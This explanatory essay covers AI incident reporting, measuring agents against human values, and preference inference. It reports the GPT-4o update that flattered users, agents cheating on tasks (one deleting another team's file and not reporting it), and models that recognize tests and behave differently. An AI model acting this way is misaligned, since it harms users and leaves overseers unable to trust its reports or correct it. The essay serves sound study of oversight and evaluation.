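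US commitments on the most advanced AI are voluntary, so a company that missed their deadlines wouldn't break the law. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could check whether a company records its incidents and completes its repairs.

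### The case for mandatory reporting, and the objections

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that rare failures are easier to recognize when somebody can see all of them. Ten shops that rent the same model might each see one strange closure and dismiss it, but a regulator with all ten reports could recognize a common fault. Voluntary reporting also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because they look less safe than competitors that stay silent.

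The Waymo case shows why it matters which events companies must report. US rules require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, but not cases where a car passes a bus without hitting anything. Waymo's monitoring recorded such a case on September 22, but the file that opened NHTSA's investigation 25 days later lists only the media report.

Reporting incidents costs money. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for video of every incident, all related tests and software changes, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day, up to a total of about $139 million. A large company can afford the staff to answer such a request, but a small one would struggle. Requiring a short standard report, and asking detailed questions only about serious or repeated incidents, would reduce the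 cost.

Companies also worry that their reports will become evidence in lawsuits, which gives them a reason to define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them. American aviation addresses this partly through a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Keeping NHTSA's totals secret protects company information, but it also prevents parents in Austin from judging whether the repair worked. A regulator could keep the details of each incident confidential and still publish the number of incidents and bus encounters.

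Under-reporting is harder to solve, because a legal duty to report doesn't help if nobody notices the failure. Austin's bus drivers had reported none of the violations the cameras recorded. The deadlines in Article 73 start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. Article 72's duty to collect data should partly correct this, provided authorities check how companies look for failures as well as how many they report. A company that audits every closure will probably report more wrongful closures than one that waits for complaints, even if the first company's agent is safer.

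## Checking whether outcomes match human values

The shop's audits and repairs rely on its definition of a wrongful closure. The agent could stay within its limit and still serve customers badly. It might rarely close the wrong account because it talks most customers out of closing any account. To find out whether the agent does what people value, the shop also has to look for failures that its definition leaves out.

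### Rules, wishes and results

The shop wants its agent to respect customers who decide to leave, so it writes a rule that the agent may offer a discount once and must close the account if the customer still wants to go. The shop then has three things to check, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | What a good result leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent follow the written rule? | Transcripts and tool logs | Whether customers want this rule |
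| Does the rule express what people want? | Surveys and interviews, including with customers who left | Whether the agent follows it, and whether customers benefit |
| Do the results benefit the people affected? | Follow-up weeks or months later, ideally comparing randomly chosen groups | What caused the benefit, if there was no comparison group, and whether everyone shares it |

An AI agent can follow a rule, treat a customer well, or leave the customer better off without doing the other two. For example, a company might tell its agent to offer a discount to anyone closing an account. An agent that makes this offer to a woman closing her late husband's account follows the rule, but few people would want it to. Skipping the offer would break the rule but treat her better. Another customer might be glad of the discount, stay, and pay for a delivery membership all year without using it.

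Red teaming, replay and runtime checks mostly test whether an agent follows existing rules, and provide much less evidence about whether those rules are good.

### Turning values into measurements

Nobody can measure respect directly, so developers use proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for what people care about. One proxy is compliance with a written rule. A program can count how many discounts the agent offers, but the count won't show whether the agent's single offer makes the customer feel guilty for leaving.

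People can judge this better. The shop might have two employees read the same 100 transcripts and decide whether the agent treated each customer with respect.

| | Second employee: respectful | Second employee: disrespectful |
|---|---|---|
| First employee: respectful | 80 | 10 |
| First employee: disrespectful | 5 | 5 |

The employees agree on 85 transcripts, which sounds good. But they both call most transcripts respectful, so they would often agree even if they judged at random. The first says "respectful" 90% of the time and the second 85%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of transcripts. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

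κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. At 0.32, the two employees agree only a little more than they would by chance, so a score based on one employee's judgment would depend heavily on which employee the shop asked.

Kappa is hard to use for rare failures because one or two cases can change it a lot. If two people each flag two wrongful closures among 10,000 cases and have one in common, they agree on 99.98% of cases, but kappa is only 0.5. It would be 1 if they had flagged the same two cases and about 0 if they had flagged none in common. A high kappa also doesn't prove that the raters are right. Two employees who both see departing customers as disloyal may agree perfectly and still misjudge what customers consider respectful.

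Model graders are often biased toward longer answers, whichever of two answers they see first, and text from their own model family. The shop can test for the order effect by showing a grader 100 pairs of replies in both orders. If the grader's choice changes with the order in 20 pairs, the shop should treat those 20 as ties. The shop can also add harmless padding to a reply to see if the score rises, and compare graders from different companies. If the people who wrote the reference labels have the same bias as the grader, correcting for the grader's error rate won't remove it.

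### When people disagree

The shop should read the 15 transcripts on which its employees disagreed. Some disagreements will come from unclear instructions, which the shop can rewrite. Others will remain because the employees value different things. For example, one employee may think "we'd be sorry to lose you" is friendly, while the other thinks it is manipulative. Averaging the scores would hide these differences.

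Such differences are common. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. It also cites evidence that people from one culture disagree about which choices are rational, that some change their minds after hearing an argument, and that the order of survey questions can affect how people describe their values. The shop should ask some raters the same questions again in a different order before treating their answers as settled.

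When a disagreement is real, somebody has to decide what the agent will do. Suppose 5% of the people who close accounts do it for a relative who has died. The shop asks them and the other 95% whether they approve of each of two possible rules.

| Rule | Approval among bereaved relatives | Approval among everyone else | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent offers a discount | 10% | 90% | 86% |
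| The agent makes no offer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The agent makes no offer to bereaved relatives but offers everyone else a discount | 80% | 90% | 89.5% |

If the shop had to choose one rule for everyone, a majority vote would favor the discount. A minimum protection for each group, such as requiring approval from at least 70% of its members, would rule it out. Separate settings for each group work best here, but the agent has to know which customers are bereaved. It could ask, although some people won't want to say.

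Majority choice suits matters of taste, such as how formal the agent should sound. A minimum protection makes more sense when the wrong choice could seriously hurt a small group, because a large majority's mild preference could otherwise outweigh the harm. Separate settings work best when people's wishes differ and the wrong setting does little damage. They would be dangerous for identity checks, since an impostor would choose the setting with the fewest questions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

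### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI wrote that statement after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

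OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the update's sycophancy to training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

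OpenAI's written rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged this behavior, but none of the company's pre-release tests specifically measured whether the model followed that rule. The model did well in general behavior tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, which is a poor proxy for whether the replies were good for them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

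An average can also hide harm to a few people. If an update raised the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 82% but pushed one user in 10,000 toward something dangerous, those users' ratings could lower that share by at most 0.01 percentage points. The shop's ratings can also miss harm because customers give them right after a conversation. A customer who has just lost the wrong account may give the polite agent full marks because they haven't noticed the loss yet.

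OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over a model's behavior even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. This seems sensible, although one case can't show that such impressions are reliable. Testers may have had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. A company could check how reliable these impressions are by having testers write down their concerns before each release and later counting how many were justified.

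### Which values appear in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express, whereas thumbs-up ratings measure how users react to a model. The study began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A model removed those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in Claude's replies, using short labels such as "patient wellbeing." It included values that Claude only implied, for instance by suggesting one kind of solution over another. The researchers then grouped the labels and checked which ones appeared unusually often in each kind of task.

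"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values expressed by Claude. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when people wanted harmful or unethical content.

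The method also detected a few unwelcome values such as "dominance" and "amorality," most of them at rates of about 0.01%. These led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety training), which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams. In about a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues note that this could be appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which.

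In this study, Claude models graded Claude's own conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too often. People checked the labels for 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% of the results, but they would probably have agreed less if they had written their own lists before seeing the model's. The researchers also used Clio's privacy protections, which hide rare problems. The results are good evidence about which values Claude usually expressed, but they don't establish whether users wanted those values or benefited from them.

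### Agents that succeed by cheating

An agent can also complete a task in a way that nobody wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A test that checked only the free space would have counted the run as a success.

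Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times, and averages the share of runs in which the model cheats. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so one model's cheating rate is a poor guide to another's, even when both come from the same developer.

These averages don't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A score of 8.0% could mean that an agent cheats in 8% of runs of every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. In the second case, a buyer whose work resembled those two scenarios would have a serious problem. Like other tests built from chosen scenarios, this one is better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will cheat in real use.

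Testers first have to decide what counts as cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses a model to read each run, and it checked that model against cases of cheating that people had identified. Because the model may still miss some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

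For every test, the shop can record whether the agent met the formal target and whether it did so as intended. Say the agent has to resolve 1,000 complaints and marks 950 as resolved. If a reviewer finds that it closed 60 of those without helping the customer, the real success rate is 89%, not 95%. Rewarding the agent for all 950 would encourage it to close more complaints without helping.

### Testing the outcome itself

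Medical researchers often test outcomes directly. In Sweden's standard breast screening, two radiologists read each scan. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this process or one that used AI software. The software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped them detect cancers.

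Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and a 29% increase in cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Both are proxy measures, and finding more cancers may not help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

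| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed that AI was at most 20% worse than the standard process, which is what the researchers had planned to test, but it didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

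The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. This difference of 11 is smaller than the difference of about 13 that chance alone would typically produce.

The detection rate could improve much more clearly than the number of interval cancers because it also rises when screening finds more cancers. The same figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Even if the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its detection rate would have been about 78%, compared with 73.8%. AI-supported screening found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening anyway, and some might never have caused harm. The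 interval cancers in the AI group were less often invasive or large, which is encouraging, but the researchers reported those counts only descriptively.

Rare outcomes need large trials because most participants provide no information about the difference. For a rare outcome, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups, and the constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 1.76 and 1.55 per 1,000, each group would need about 590,000 women, 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had. If interval cancers were 100 times as common and AI still prevented 12% of them, each group would need about 5,000 women.

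Wrongful closures are much rarer still. To confirm that a new agent had halved the rate from one in a million conversations, the shop would need about 47 million conversations with each version, which would take nearly four years if it split its traffic evenly. The shop could test a more common outcome much sooner. If 20% of customers, three months later, regret their decision to stay or leave, it would need only about 900 customers with each version to detect a fall to 15%.

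### When a short test could verify values

A short test of the agent's own values would save a lot of this work. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the idea to a driving test and work out when it could succeed. They represent a person's values as a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each situation is. An agent is aligned to within ε if:

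V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

V*(s) is the most reward that any agent could expect to collect from that point on, and V(s) is what this agent would collect. Both use the person's reward function, not the agent's.

Brown and colleagues prove that a short, exact test exists under three conditions. The agent must be rational, meaning it always chooses the actions that best serve its own reward function. That function must be a weighted sum of the same features the person cares about. The tester must be able to ask about the agent's rewards, how highly it values situations and actions, or which of two sequences of events it prefers.

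Each preference rules out some of the weights the agent might have. In the shop, suppose the agent weighs only two things, the annoyance of asking a customer one more question (q) and the harm of closing the wrong account (c). The shop thinks the harm is 10,000 times as bad as the annoyance. It asks the agent to choose between one more question and a 1-in-5,000 chance of closing the wrong account. If the agent would rather ask, then:

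c ÷ 5,000 > q, so c > 5,000q

The agent would then also ask at every higher risk. The shop next tries a risk of 1 in 20,000, where it thinks asking isn't worth the bother. If the agent agrees, c is less than 20,000q, and the agent won't ask at any lower risk either. If no real decision has a risk between those two, the shop has verified every real decision with two answers.

In one of the simple grid worlds that Brown and colleagues studied, two comparisons were also enough. The researchers also prove that if a tester can build any environment and see everything the agent would do in it, two carefully designed environments are enough to verify a rational agent in every environment with the same possible situations and rewards. In a driving simulation, where a program with known values stood in for the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed six questions. A pilot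 study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

Language models don't clearly meet any of these conditions. The shop can watch what its agent does in chosen situations, but Brown and colleagues show that observing actions can't verify alignment exactly, because an agent that acts correctly once may act differently the next time. A model's stated preferences may also have little to do with how it acts. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can recognize tests, passing any finite set of them doesn't establish how it will behave elsewhere.

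The requirement for shared features may be the hardest to meet. If the agent tracks whether the customer typed "yes" but the shop cares whether the customer wanted the closure, the agent could answer every question correctly and still close the wrong account. Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complex as necessary, that some robots can already detect when they lack a feature and ask about it, and that an approximate test is still useful. This reasonably defends the test as one source of evidence, but an approximate test loses the guarantee that made a short test attractive.

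### Why behavior alone doesn't reveal what people want

A test of values also needs a correct description of what people value. Since people often can't describe this well, researchers have tried to infer it from people's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation isn't enough by itself to determine what that person values.

They treat a person's behavior π as the product of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes:

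p(R) = π

Many combinations produce the same behavior. The table gives three explanations for a customer who types "yes" and loses the wrong account.

| What the customer wants | How the customer decides |
|---|---|
| To keep the account | Carelessly, without reading the message |
| To close the account | Sensibly |
| Nothing in particular | By typing "yes" to every message |

Scientists usually deal with competing explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and they find that this doesn't help. Take any sensible explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and assume that the person always pursues those wants in the worst possible way. The two reversals cancel out:

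(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed explanation predicts exactly the same behavior, and its program is at most slightly longer. An AI system that accepted it would try to give people the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only informally, that a sensible explanation is probably more complicated than some absurd ones, because it has to describe many human biases in detail.

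One objection is that the same reasoning would apply to physics, where absurd combinations of laws and starting conditions can also fit every observation, yet Occam's razor seems to work well. Critics add that a sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the simplest one available. These are fair points against the informal argument, but they don't remove the problem of reversed wants. A physicist who only needs predictions can ignore the difference between two theories that predict the same things, but the shop can't, because it has to know whether to restore the customer's account.

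People nevertheless guess each other's wishes fairly well every day. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by saying that people share "normative assumptions," beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from behavior alone. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that the result means nobody can know what people want. In the optimistic case, an AI system could learn what a bias is from a few labeled examples, and then make sense of everything people have written about psychology. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a more intelligent system couldn't separate them with a few examples.

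Stronger assumptions about how people choose make it possible to infer their reward function. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), if a person always acts optimally, observing them in a few well-chosen environments removes much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes instead that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. It shows that two suitable environments are then typically enough to determine the reward function, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

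Many human mistakes are systematic rather than random. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that didn't account for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night.

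Researchers can build known biases into a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and for plans that people abandon when temptation is near. In its experiment, people who saw the same choices as the program also explained them partly by such errors. This approach works only for biases that somebody has thought to include.

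Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They still had to assume either that people act close to optimally or that the program has been given their goals for some tasks. In simulations, learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the neural network that learned them planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

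Another possibility is to compare what people do with what they later approve of. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests that differences between the two could help reveal biases, since many biases affect actions more than considered judgments. Martin also points out that combining many people's preferences requires further normative assumptions.

The shop already makes this kind of comparison when a customer types "yes" to close an account and asks for it back a week later. It assumes that the later request is the one to honor, and most people would probably agree. But a customer who closed an account to stop overspending might ask for it back in a weak moment, and that request would look exactly like one from a customer who had closed an account by mistake. When customers close an account, the shop could ask which request it should follow if they change their minds.
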